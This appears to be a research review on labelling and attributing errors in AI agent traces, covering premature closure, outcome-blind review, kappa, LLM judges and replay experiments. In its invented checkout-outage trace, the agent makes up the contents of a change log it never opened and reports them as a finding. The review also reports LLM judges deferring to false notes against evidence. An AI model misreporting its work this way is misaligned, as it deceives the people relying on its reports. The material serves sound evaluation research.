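- An agent checks one thing, guesses and happens to be right. This counts as an error for Riddell and colleagues and for Zhou and colleagues, but not under the puzzle definition, which requires the arrangement to be wrong.
- An agent mentions two other causes in passing and never looks into them. Zhou and colleagues would mark this. Counting alternatives might miss it, although Riddell and colleagues also list unexplained failure to follow up a plan as a warning sign.
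- An agent pursues a wrong cause for four steps while seriously weighing others. Only the puzzle definition would mark this.

The puzzle definition requires the least judgment, because a position on the grid either can or can't lead to a solution. It works poorly for an outage, since the reviewer would need to know the true cause, and the code would then partly repeat the fact that the agent was wrong. The legal definition is closest to medicine's and applies equally to right and wrong answers, but two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether an agent "genuinely" considered an alternative.

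Procedural errors are common even in runs that reach the right answer, which is one more reason to code successful runs too. On questions with a definite answer, Zhou and colleagues found at least one procedural error in an average of 37% of the traces that reached the correct answer, with a range of 7% to 85% across systems. These figures cover all the procedural codes together, so the rate for premature closure alone can be no higher.

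### What the general taxonomies cover

A team could instead borrow a general taxonomy of agent failures, but it might miss premature closure. Several later studies draw on MAST, a set of 14 codes for systems in which several agents work together, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. Its code "premature termination" sounds like premature closure, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, defines it as stopping before the task is complete. That paper found it in 6.2% of cases. The code would probably not apply to the agent in the checkout outage, which completed its task in the sense that it was asked for a cause and gave one.

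MAST also has codes for missing or incomplete verification (8.2% in the same study) and for incorrect verification (9.1%). A reviewer could use the first for the unread change log. But these codes are about whether the agent checked its output, and an agent can check one explanation thoroughly without considering another. MAST therefore covers parts of premature closure but has no code for it.

Other taxonomies classify early stopping differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups premature termination with endless loops under control flow, separately from reasoning errors. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a code for filing a result while a request is still outstanding, and names MAST's premature termination as the code's nearest equivalent. This code is closer to the medical idea, because the agent reaches its conclusion before receiving evidence it requested.

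AgentErrorTaxonomy, introduced in *AgentDebug*, sorts failures by the part of the agent they involve: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. *TRACE* sorts them into failures of planning and action, of monitoring, and of evaluating the outcome. Both taxonomies help a developer decide what to repair, but premature closure can fit more than one category in each. The checkout agent's failure could be classed as planning, because it never planned to read the change log, or as reflection, because it never questioned its first guess.

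Some studies report errors similar to premature closure. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 traces and identified "premature action without grounding" as a recurring pattern. For example, an agent guesses how a database is organised instead of inspecting it. This differs from premature closure because an agent can act too early long before it reaches a conclusion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports premature consensus and ignored corrections, which roughly correspond to premature closure and anchoring in a group.

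A team could also let a language model write all the codes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents a system that derives 15 to 30 codes from an agent's own traces. This saves a lot of work and may reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. But the codes are specific to one agent and one kind of task, so they are a poor basis for comparing agents with physicians. To make that comparison, a team has to write its own entry for premature closure or adapt the one from *LexAgentHallu*.

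### Writing the entry

A workable entry for an agent that investigates outages might read as follows.

- **Definition.** The agent gives a final answer before examining a reasonable alternative or making a check that the answer needs.
- **Mark it if** the reviewer can name the alternative or the check, and the agent had a tool that would have tested it.
- **Do not mark it if** the agent states its answer early but then tests the alternatives, if an earlier result had already ruled them out, or if the software forced it to stop.
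- **Record** the step at which the agent gave its answer, its stated reason for stopping (if any) and the missing check.
- **Ignore** whether the answer was right.

Requiring the reviewer to name a tool makes the code more objective. Without this requirement, a strict reviewer could apply the code to almost every run, since almost any investigation could have gone further.

The exception for forced stops has no close equivalent in the medical schemes. Zhou and colleagues allowed an agent at most eight steps, after which the software made it answer from whatever it had found. Such an answer can look exactly like premature closure even though the agent never decided to stop, so it should have a separate code.

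The codebook also has to specify how many errors to mark. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed traces, labelled only the first unsuccessful part of each task and ignored slips that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome. This method is useful for finding root causes, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. But it would make premature closure appear rare, because premature closure by definition happens when the agent stops, and any earlier failure would be labelled instead.

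A long codebook is hard to apply consistently. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST's 14 codes to four broader categories that a reviewer can observe in a trace. Its reviewers first practised on examples with known labels. A team mainly interested in diagnosis could start with the stage codes, plus codes for anchoring, premature closure and the errors found only in agents, and add others when it finds an error that none of these describes.

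### Coding the checkout outage

The earlier version of the checkout outage ended after two queries. In this longer invented run, an agent faces the same failure, again caused by the cut in database connections just before 14:00. The stage codes come from DEER, with "test" meaning a tool call, and the bias codes from Croskerry's catalogue.

| Step | What the agent does and writes | Stage code | Bias code |
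|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries memory use, which is 94%. Suggests a memory leak. | None | None |
| 2 | Opens the memory graph: level until about 14:00, then a jump. Writes that this confirms a leak. | Testing: misread result | Anchoring |
| 3 | Searches the error log and finds hundreds of requests that timed out waiting for a database connection. Writes that the leak must be slowing the database. | Testing: misread result | Anchoring |
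| 4 | Writes that it will assume the change log shows nothing relevant. Does not open it. | Testing: needed test not ordered | None |
| 5 | Restarts the service, and memory use falls to 40%. Writes that this proves there was a leak. | Assessment: too much weight on one cause | Confirmation bias |
| 6 | Queries memory again five minutes later: 71% and rising. Calls this a normal warm-up. | Follow-up: misread result | Anchoring |
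| 7 | Answers that a leak caused the outage, that no configuration change preceded it, and that the restart fixed it. Never tests whether a customer can pay. | Assessment: correct cause not considered. Follow-up: fix not checked | Premature closure |

Step 1 has no code because a first guess is not an error. The restart in step 5 is like the steroids in the vasculitis case because it empties the memory regardless of what filled it.

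The stage codes give a developer concrete things to change, such as requiring the agent to read the change log before it names a cause and to make a test purchase after every fix. But the mistakes in steps 2, 3 and 6 look like the same mistake, and the stage codes obscure this because two are coded as testing and the other as follow-up. The bias codes make the pattern obvious because they show that the agent explained away evidence against a leak three times. Requiring it to read the change log may therefore not help, as Croskerry's objection to DEER would suggest.

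Neither medical scheme fully describes step 4. The stage code records that the agent didn't open the log, but not that it made up the log's contents and reported them as a finding in step 7. This may be the most serious error in the run for a reader of the final answer, because the answer rules out the true cause based on a log the agent never opened. Step 4 needs the code for assumed tool output.

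The codes also depend on different parts of the trace. If the agent had recorded only its tool calls, their results and its final answer, a reviewer could still see that it never opened the change log and never tested a purchase. The reviewer could also mark premature closure, because the entry above requires only a final answer and a missing check. But the reviewer could not mark anchoring, confirmation bias or the misread results, because each of those codes depends on what the agent wrote about what it saw.

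In this run the reviewer made seven stage marks and five bias marks, three of them for anchoring. A longer run offers more chances to make the same mistake, so these totals partly measure length. To compare runs, a team should record whether each code occurs at all, and keep the step numbers to find where the run went wrong.

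## Getting error labels that do not depend on the outcome

The codebook entry for premature closure ends with an instruction to ignore whether the agent's answer was right. Reviewers who know the outcome can't reliably follow that instruction. In several experiments, physicians judged the same reasoning more harshly when the case ended badly. If reviewers of agent traces do the same, failed runs will appear to contain more errors than successful ones even when the agents reasoned equally well.

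### How the outcome changes a review

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of a diagnostic workup and asked them to pick the biases they saw from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

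The participants also disagreed about which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, at or barely above chance. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from among the generalists in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were already familiar with the subject. The cases were ambiguous, so agreement might be better on clearer ones.

Two related effects could explain the doubling. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable once it is known. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person who made it knew at the time. Hindsight bias is especially well documented. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it.

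*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured both outcome bias and hindsight bias. In the experiment, 191 Dutch physicians rated the care in four cases after being randomly told that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of physicians who knew no outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 88% after a good outcome and 44% after a bad one. Physicians who knew of the bad outcome also thought it had been more likely (32%, compared with 15% among those who knew no outcome). Hindsight bias probably contributes to outcome bias, because a physician who fails to guard against a likely danger seems careless.

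Good outcomes can distort a review too. In a case of chest pain with poor care, 8% of physicians rated the care as adequate when they did not know the outcome, and 24% did when they knew the patient had recovered. The outcome made no difference only in the case with excellent care. A reviewer who knows the results may therefore find too many errors in failed runs and miss some in successful ones.

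Reviewers' comments may not reveal that the outcome influenced their scores. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors scored trainee physicians who had each failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. On a ten-point scale where 6 is the lowest pass, the average score was 6.26 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the missed diagnosis caused harm. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' feedback was about the trainee's process, not the result. Van Sassen and colleagues suggest that knowing about an error leads supervisors to look for the mistakes behind it. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their feedback, and the scores did not change, so asking reviewers to reflect is unlikely to be enough to remove the outcome's influence.

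### Measuring agreement with kappa

A second reviewer shows how far the labels depend on who is reading. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement used in the medical studies, has this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers mark 100 traces for premature closure. Both say yes on 20 and both say no on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer saying yes on 10 of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer said yes on 30 traces in all, so if their marks were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the traces and no on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

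kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The reviewers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa is hard to interpret for rare codes. Suppose the same reviewers both mark fabricated evidence on 2 traces, both leave it unmarked on 90, and each mark it on 4 traces where the other does not. They agree on 92% of traces, but kappa is only 0.29 because chance would produce 89% agreement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a conversational agent, therefore also reports a version adjusted for how common the code is. For a code with two values, this is twice the observed agreement minus one. In the audit, the code for giving advice had an ordinary kappa of 0.65 and an adjusted kappa of 0.92.

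In the invented example, the adjusted kappa is 0.84, which overstates the reviewers' agreement. They agreed on only two of the ten traces that at least one of them marked for fabricated evidence. It is best to report the counts alongside either version of kappa.

High agreement also does not show that the labels are correct or independent of the outcome. If two reviewers know which runs failed and both mark premature closure on every failure and no success, their kappa is 1 even if neither has read a trace. Riddell and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.92 on 30 traces, but this result has a similar weakness because the model that wrote the labels could apparently see the correct answers.

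### Replacing opinion with rules

Another way to make labels consistent is to define each error as a sequence of recorded actions and let a program search for it. Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, did this with 71 pathologists, from first-year trainees to recently qualified specialists. The pathologists diagnosed skin diseases from digital microscope slides in 2,230 completed cases, entering their findings, hypotheses and diagnoses into the software as they went. Before each set of cases, they had 20 minutes to study the relevant diseases, which reduced the risk that the program would label a lack of knowledge as bias.

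The program applied rules for eight biases, including "search satisficing", which the researchers linked to premature closure. The program marked this bias when a pathologist entered a hypothesis, accepted it as the diagnosis without entering a finding in between, and closed the case immediately, but only if the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

The program found at least one bias in 51.2% of the cases with a wrong diagnosis and at least one heuristic in 21.0% of the cases with a correct one. Crowley and colleagues called a mental shortcut a "bias" if it led to a wrong diagnosis and a "heuristic" if it led to a correct one. Several of the rules could apply only to a wrong diagnosis. For example, the program would not record search satisficing for a pathologist who closed a case without checking anything but happened to give a complete and correct diagnosis. Because the definitions depend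 on the outcome, the comparison can't show that hasty reasoning was more common in the cases with a wrong diagnosis.

A rule for agents can easily avoid this problem by leaving out the condition that the answer was wrong. For example, a program could mark a run if the agent's final answer is the first cause it named and it made no tool calls in between. The program can apply this rule to every run, and the team can then compare successes with failures.

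Fixed rules always give the same label to the same trace, and a program can apply them to thousands of traces with little effort, but the labels can still be wrong. Crowley and colleagues had to choose thresholds with little guidance from earlier research, and they acknowledge that their results depend on those choices. Their program also missed anything a pathologist did without entering it. This is less of a problem with agents, whose tool calls are all in the log, but a rule still can't determine whether a query was relevant. The rule above would miss an agent that made one pointless query before answering. Rules are therefore best for events a program can count, such as unopened logs and repeated queries. A reviewer still has to judge whether an agent overlooked a reasonable alternative.

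### Errors in successful debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons of errors in failed and successful runs in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debates in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for at most five rounds, on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. The researchers built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates that had lasted more than one round. They then had GPT-5.4-nano look for errors in 500 successful debates without showing it the outcome or the correct answer.

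It found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates, with an average of 2.4 errors per debate. The comparison with failures uses 2,277 failed debates from the same six question sets, weighted to match the mix of questions in the successful ones.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
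| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Persistent wrong framing means keeping a flawed interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation appears. Premature consensus means agreeing too early, or following the majority, without independently checking the answer. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them better.

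However, only the successful debates were labelled using outcome-blind instructions. For the failed debates, GPT-5.4-nano had to describe how each agent contributed to the failure, produce three to eight labels, and end by summarising why the debate failed. For the successful ones, it could return an empty list. This difference would probably create some gap between the two groups even if the debates were equally flawed. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions differed and interpret only large gaps. Communication errors were more common in the successful debates (35% compared with 18%), which they attribute mostly to minor problems that only the outcome-blind instructions picked up.

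The definitions are also a problem, because a reviewer who marks "persistent wrong framing" has to decide that the framing was wrong, which is much easier after learning that the answer was wrong. The 8% and 60% figures may reflect a real difference, but we can't tell from them how large it is.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is better controlled. To train a system that warns of errors before they happen, Pitre and colleagues assembled 152 pairs of debates. Both debates in a pair addressed the same question, but one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. A different model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled all 304 debates without seeing the outcome. It labelled 134 of them as having premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. In the larger comparison, that label had appeared 3.5 times as often in failures as in successes.

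Blinding may not be the whole explanation. Pairing by question also removes differences in difficulty, which could explain part of the larger gap, and the paired debates tended to be longer. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that premature consensus alone separates failed debates from successful ones. The researchers did not repeat this test for persistent wrong framing.

The labels were moderately consistent. When GPT-6 Luna labelled premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62. In a separate check, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their final judgments well. But that check included only failures, so it could not show whether knowing the outcome had influenced the labels.

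The rate of 91.2% also depends on what counts as an error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marked errors in individual stretches of a trace and found that most successful runs had one error or none. In successful runs, 6.3% of stretches were marked as errors, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. Similarly, *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* reports that most of the reasoning faults reviewers found in patient records had caused no harm.

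Pitre and colleagues' findings on team design are more reliable because they are based on how often the final answer was wrong, which doesn't depend on error labels. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, giving the agents access to supporting evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a minority that had started with the right answer. Adding a supervisor made groups switch answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, and assigning roles such as sceptic or verifier had no detectable effect.

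Access to evidence also reduced premature consensus, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers counted errors only in failed debates, so anything that prevents failures will lower the count, even if the agents agree just as hastily in debates that reach the right answer.

### Language models as reviewers

Teams often use language models to label traces because people can't read thousands of them. Claims about the outcome can also sway these models, known as judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges full traces and tools for checking the agents' work. They then added a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the run and found that it failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without the note. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been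 correct.

In a separate test with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge in notes that a trace contained a particular kind of error led it to mark more kinds of error. This is similar to what happens when a labelling prompt presupposes failure.

Having the judge investigate more thoroughly may not help. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then changed its verdict to match the note. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that judges should weigh such information against the evidence rather than simply be denied it. That makes sense when the aim is a correct verdict on the run, but the outcome has to stay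 hidden when the aim is to compare errors in successes and failures.

A related experiment suggests that the form of the instructions also matters. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models write lessons from simulated runs in which an agent chose the more reliable of two tools and the tool failed by chance. In later sessions, models that read such a lesson chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. The original instructions for writing lessons differed for successes and failures. Asking the writer to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions for both outcomes, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. The last version changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show which one helped, but a labelling prompt can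 easily include both.

### A procedure for labelling traces

The following procedure applies to people and, except where it says otherwise, to a model used as judge.

1. **Hide the outcome.** Someone who will not code the traces should remove the score, the correct answer, any reaction from a user, and file names that reveal the result. Reviewers may still guess the outcome from the trace, so ask them to record a guess after coding. If the guesses are much better than chance, the labels may still depend on the outcome.

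2. **Cut the trace at the decision.** To judge whether the agent in the checkout outage misread the memory graph at step 2, a reviewer should see only steps 1 and 2. The database timeouts at step 3 would make the earlier reading look more careless than it was. Once the reviewer has recorded a judgment that can't be changed, show the next step. For premature closure, the cut comes immediately after the final answer.

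3. **Mix in successes.** Where possible, pair a success with a failure on the same task, so that difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Give the same instructions for both and allow "no error" as an answer. A sample that is half failures needs reweighting before it can describe the agent's ordinary work. If the agent fails on 20% of its runs, the overall rate of an error is 0.2 × its rate in failures + 0.8 × its rate in successes.

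4. **Use two coders.** In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, two people first coded the same 40 turns of conversation and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then coded 200 new turns independently. For codes that require judgment, Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, suggest a scale instead of a yes or no, which keeps a record of the doubtful cases. They report mixed evidence on whether a second reviewer makes the final judgment more accurate, but without one there is no way to calculate agreement. Coders should settle their disagreements before anyone reveals the outcomes.

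5. **Report kappa for each code.** An average over all codes can hide one on which the coders agree no better than chance. *Vibe to Code* (2026), a study of design work with generative AI, prints the counts behind the kappa for each of its nine codes, so readers can check the calculation. The sample also has to be large enough: if a code applies to one run in ten, 30 traces will contain only about three examples.

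6. **Check any model judge against people.** Compare its labels with the settled human labels for each code, separately for successes and failures. It also helps to plant known errors in clean traces, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) does, because any error the judge reports in an untouched trace is then a false alarm. To test for outcome bias, give the judge the same traces twice, once labelled as successes and once as failures, and compare the number of errors it marks. Repeat the checks when the agent changes, since *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that the error rate of an unchanged judge can differ from one version of an agent to the next.

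Once the labels are final, the team can reveal the outcomes and read the failed traces again. A reviewer who knows that the cause of the checkout outage was in the change log will much more easily notice that the agent never opened that log. Errors found this way are useful for repairing the agent, but the team should record them separately and leave them out of any comparison between failures and successes.

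## Finding what caused the failure

A label can describe a run accurately without explaining why the run failed. Suppose an agent investigates 100 easy outages and 100 hard ones. It finds the cause of 80% of the easy outages and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not it anchors. It anchors in 60 of the hard investigations and 10 of the easy ones.

| | Easy outages solved | Hard outages solved | All outages solved |
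|---|---|---|---|
| Agent anchored | 8 of 10 | 12 of 60 | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Agent did not anchor | 72 of 90 | 8 of 40 | 80 of 130 (62%) |

In this example, the success rate is 33 percentage points lower when the agent anchors, but anchoring does no harm. Hard outages cause both the anchoring and the wrong answers. The associations that Riddell and colleagues found between errors and wrong answers could have arisen in the same way, and hiding the outcome from reviewers would not have prevented it. Even runs on the same task can differ in other ways. For instance, a tool that times out in some runs could leave the agent with only one theory and also keep it from finding the answer.

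Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a finished trace cannot tell a failure's cause from something that merely accompanied it, even if they don't know the outcome. In one analysis, they examined how attacks that make agents act unsafely reach those agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this figure mainly reflected the test's design, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way.

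### Bias or missing knowledge

Medical researchers face the same problem with patient records, and they disagree about what causes most errors. Croskerry and Graber emphasise biased reasoning. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) notes that Graber studied 100 diagnostic errors and attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge. Zwaan and Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education, think such reviews underestimate how often missing knowledge causes errors.

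They argue in part that the label "premature closure" can be circular. A physician who gives a wrong diagnosis has necessarily stopped before reaching the right one, so the label may only restate that the diagnosis was wrong. Missing knowledge can also look like premature closure in a chart, and Braun and colleagues suspected this had happened with Graber's cases. Besides, experienced physicians rely more on quick recognition than novices do, which would be odd if quick thinking were the main source of error.

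Experiments give the other side some support. When Al Essa and colleagues added a misleading detail to a case, students' accuracy fell although their knowledge had not changed. But an experiment designed to mislead people can't show how often bias causes errors in ordinary practice.

Mamede and colleagues tested how knowledge interacts with availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for example because the physician has just seen a case of it. To induce the bias, they first had 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam rate suggested diagnoses for written cases. They randomly assigned each resident a set of cases that included either hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, or heart attack and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder.

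All the residents then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled diseases in the first set and four those in the second, but the correct diagnoses were different. For example, a patient with coeliac disease can look like one with inflammatory bowel disease. Finally, the residents had up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it was associated with a given disease. The researchers divided the residents into two equal groups by how well they recognised the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases.

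On the four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen, residents with weaker knowledge wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for residents with stronger knowledge. On the other four cases, the groups hardly differed (0.61 and 0.52). The increase within the weaker group, from 0.61 to 0.97, narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effect of the recent cases differed significantly between the two groups. Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each of the cases meant to mislead them, so residents with stronger knowledge don't seem to have resisted the bias by thinking longer.

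The researchers randomized only the exposure to earlier cases. They measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways, such as general ability. Still, the results suggest that bias and missing knowledge can produce an error together. The recent case brought a wrong diagnosis to mind, and residents who knew the distinguishing findings were better able to reject it. A reviewer could correctly label such an error "availability bias", yet teaching the distinguishing findings might prevent more errors than warning physicians about the bias. In an earlier study, the same group found that improving physicians' knowledge of the diseases made them less susceptible to the bias.

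### Replaying a run from the suspect step

A hospital can't return a patient to the day of the first scan to see what happens if the physician reads it differently. A developer can do something very close to that with an agent. A replay restarts a run from a chosen step, with or without a change. To test a suspected error, the developer should:

1. Restore the agent's context, and the systems it was working on, to their state just before the suspect step.
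2. Replace that step with a corrected one and let the agent continue on its own.
3. Do the same with the original step unchanged.
4. Repeat both versions many times and compare the success rates.

The unchanged replays are needed because some failures disappear without any correction. *MASIF* (2026) compared corrected and unchanged replays in seven multi-agent set-ups. In four of them, correcting a step rescued substantially more failures than restarting from it unchanged. But on GSMPlus, a set of maths problems, unchanged replays alone rescued 42.1% of failures, and the corrections added no clear benefit.

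This makes it hard to interpret experiments without unchanged replays. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, had a language model propose a faulty step and edit the plan or instructions there, then ran the agents three times from that point. On GSMPlus, 49% of these runs succeeded. On other tasks, they counted a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Suppose each run had a 42% chance of succeeding without any useful correction. The chance of at least two successes would be

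3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³ ≈ 0.38

so the rule would validate 38% of suspicions that were entirely wrong. The problem is smaller where agents rarely recover by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, rerunning the whole task up to three times rescued at most 6.9% of 536 failures on web tasks, while a single correction at a suspect step rescued 20.15%.

Suppose a developer thinks that the longer checkout run failed because the agent misread the memory graph as confirming a leak. In the corrected step, it writes only that a sudden jump is unusual for a leak. The developer runs 20 replays of each version. The agent finds the true cause in 4 of the unchanged replays (20%) and 13 of the corrected ones (65%). A rough 95% interval for the difference is

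0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.45 ± 0.27

or 18 to 72 percentage points. The misreading therefore probably contributed to this failure, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. It also can't be the whole explanation, since 7 of the corrected replays failed. With only five replays of each version and the same success rates, the margin would be about 55 points and the interval would include zero.

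The result also applies to only one run. To find out whether anchoring often causes failures, the developer would have to repeat the test on many failed runs and average the differences. If there are many runs, a few replays of each can be enough.

A correction can also leak the answer. If the corrected step suggested looking for a recent configuration change, the agent might succeed only because the developer had told it where to look. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) limits this risk in a benchmark where models diagnose failed runs from a simulated online retailer. Each model may replace only one action, and the software removes free-text explanations from it, so the correction can't contain a plan. Developers can also test for leaks by making the same correction at an unrelated step. If it helps just as much there, the information in the correction probably explains the improvement.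 Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step as controls.

Restoring the original state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restarted five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed, and adding it removed every mismatch. Developers should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with other copies. Canale and Soulis do this for the steps before the correction, checking that every tool result matches the record exactly.

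### Choosing which step to test

Replaying every step of a long run many times takes a lot of compute, so developers need a way to choose which steps to replay. Many methods have a language model read the trace and name the decisive step. A common test of these methods is Who&When, a dataset in which people labelled the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best of the first methods tested on Who&When named the right step only about 14% of the time.

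Newer methods do better. In *RAFFLES* (2025), a judge proposes a step and revises its answer after other evaluators comment on its reasoning. *AgentDebugX* rechecks its own diagnosis over several rounds. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) generate rules that a run should follow and give the judge a list of violations. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) organise the evidence from long traces before asking for a diagnosis.

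| Method | Failed runs | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| *RAFFLES* | Who&When, systems generated by an algorithm | 51.6% |
| *RAFFLES* | Who&When, systems built by hand | 27.6% |
| *AgentDebugX* | Who&When | 28.8% |
| Barke and colleagues | Cloud incidents, median of 3 steps | 82.5% |
| Barke and colleagues | Retail customer service, median of 36 steps | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues | Web and file tasks, median of 33 steps | 36.4% |
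| Barke and colleagues | Mixed tasks from other datasets, median of 10 steps | 61.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 long runs from five sources | 24.1% |

*Where LLM Agents Fail And How They Can Learn From Failures*, which introduced AgentDebug, reports that the tool's step accuracy was 17% higher than that of the strongest method it was compared with.

Much of the variation comes from the length of the runs. Where the median run had only three steps, Barke and colleagues' judge was right 80.2% of the time even without the list of violations. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, which left many later steps where a judge could mistake a symptom for the cause. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which an agent based its plan on the wrong assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Their method instead identified the cause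 as a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

The labels are also uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the labelled step doubtful in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been reasonable answers.

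A method may also score well without analyzing the failure. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failures in existing test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that even where the decisive step tended to fall mid-run, a rule that ignored the content of the trace did 3.3 times better than chance. A method that located steps without labels did not beat that rule.

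*ReplayRCA* scores each diagnosis without labels, by testing whether the correction works. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that agents tended to repeat and that rarely disappeared on restart. They asked 13 models to choose a step and replace the action there. Corrections by the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate 51.3 percentage points above that of unchanged replays. Differences between the models were too uncertain to support a ranking, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

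This result can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures in the table, because a correction can make a failed run succeed without fixing its earliest error. Ma and colleagues found that any of several corrections could do this for the same run, so a run may have no single decisive step. In the checkout outage, a developer might succeed either by correcting the agent's reading of the graph or by making it open the change log two steps later.

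Replays can still show how long a run remained recoverable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the success rate of fresh continuations from different points in a run. It places the "point of no return" at the earliest tested point where that rate is almost certainly below 15%. Under its statistical rule, 16 continuations that all failed would be enough. This point depends on the agent, since a better agent might recover from the same position.

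Shah warns that an early step can appear important because restarting there gives the agent another chance at every later decision. He therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still significantly improves the outcome. He also points out that errors can interact. If a run fails only when the agent makes two errors together, correcting either one rescues it, so each looks fully responsible. Shah's method divides the responsibility between them, but he validated it only on small artificial examples. In other runs, correcting one error may not be enough. The agent in the checkout run explained away contrary evidence three times, so correcting the first instance might achieve little if the agent makes the same mistake at the next step.

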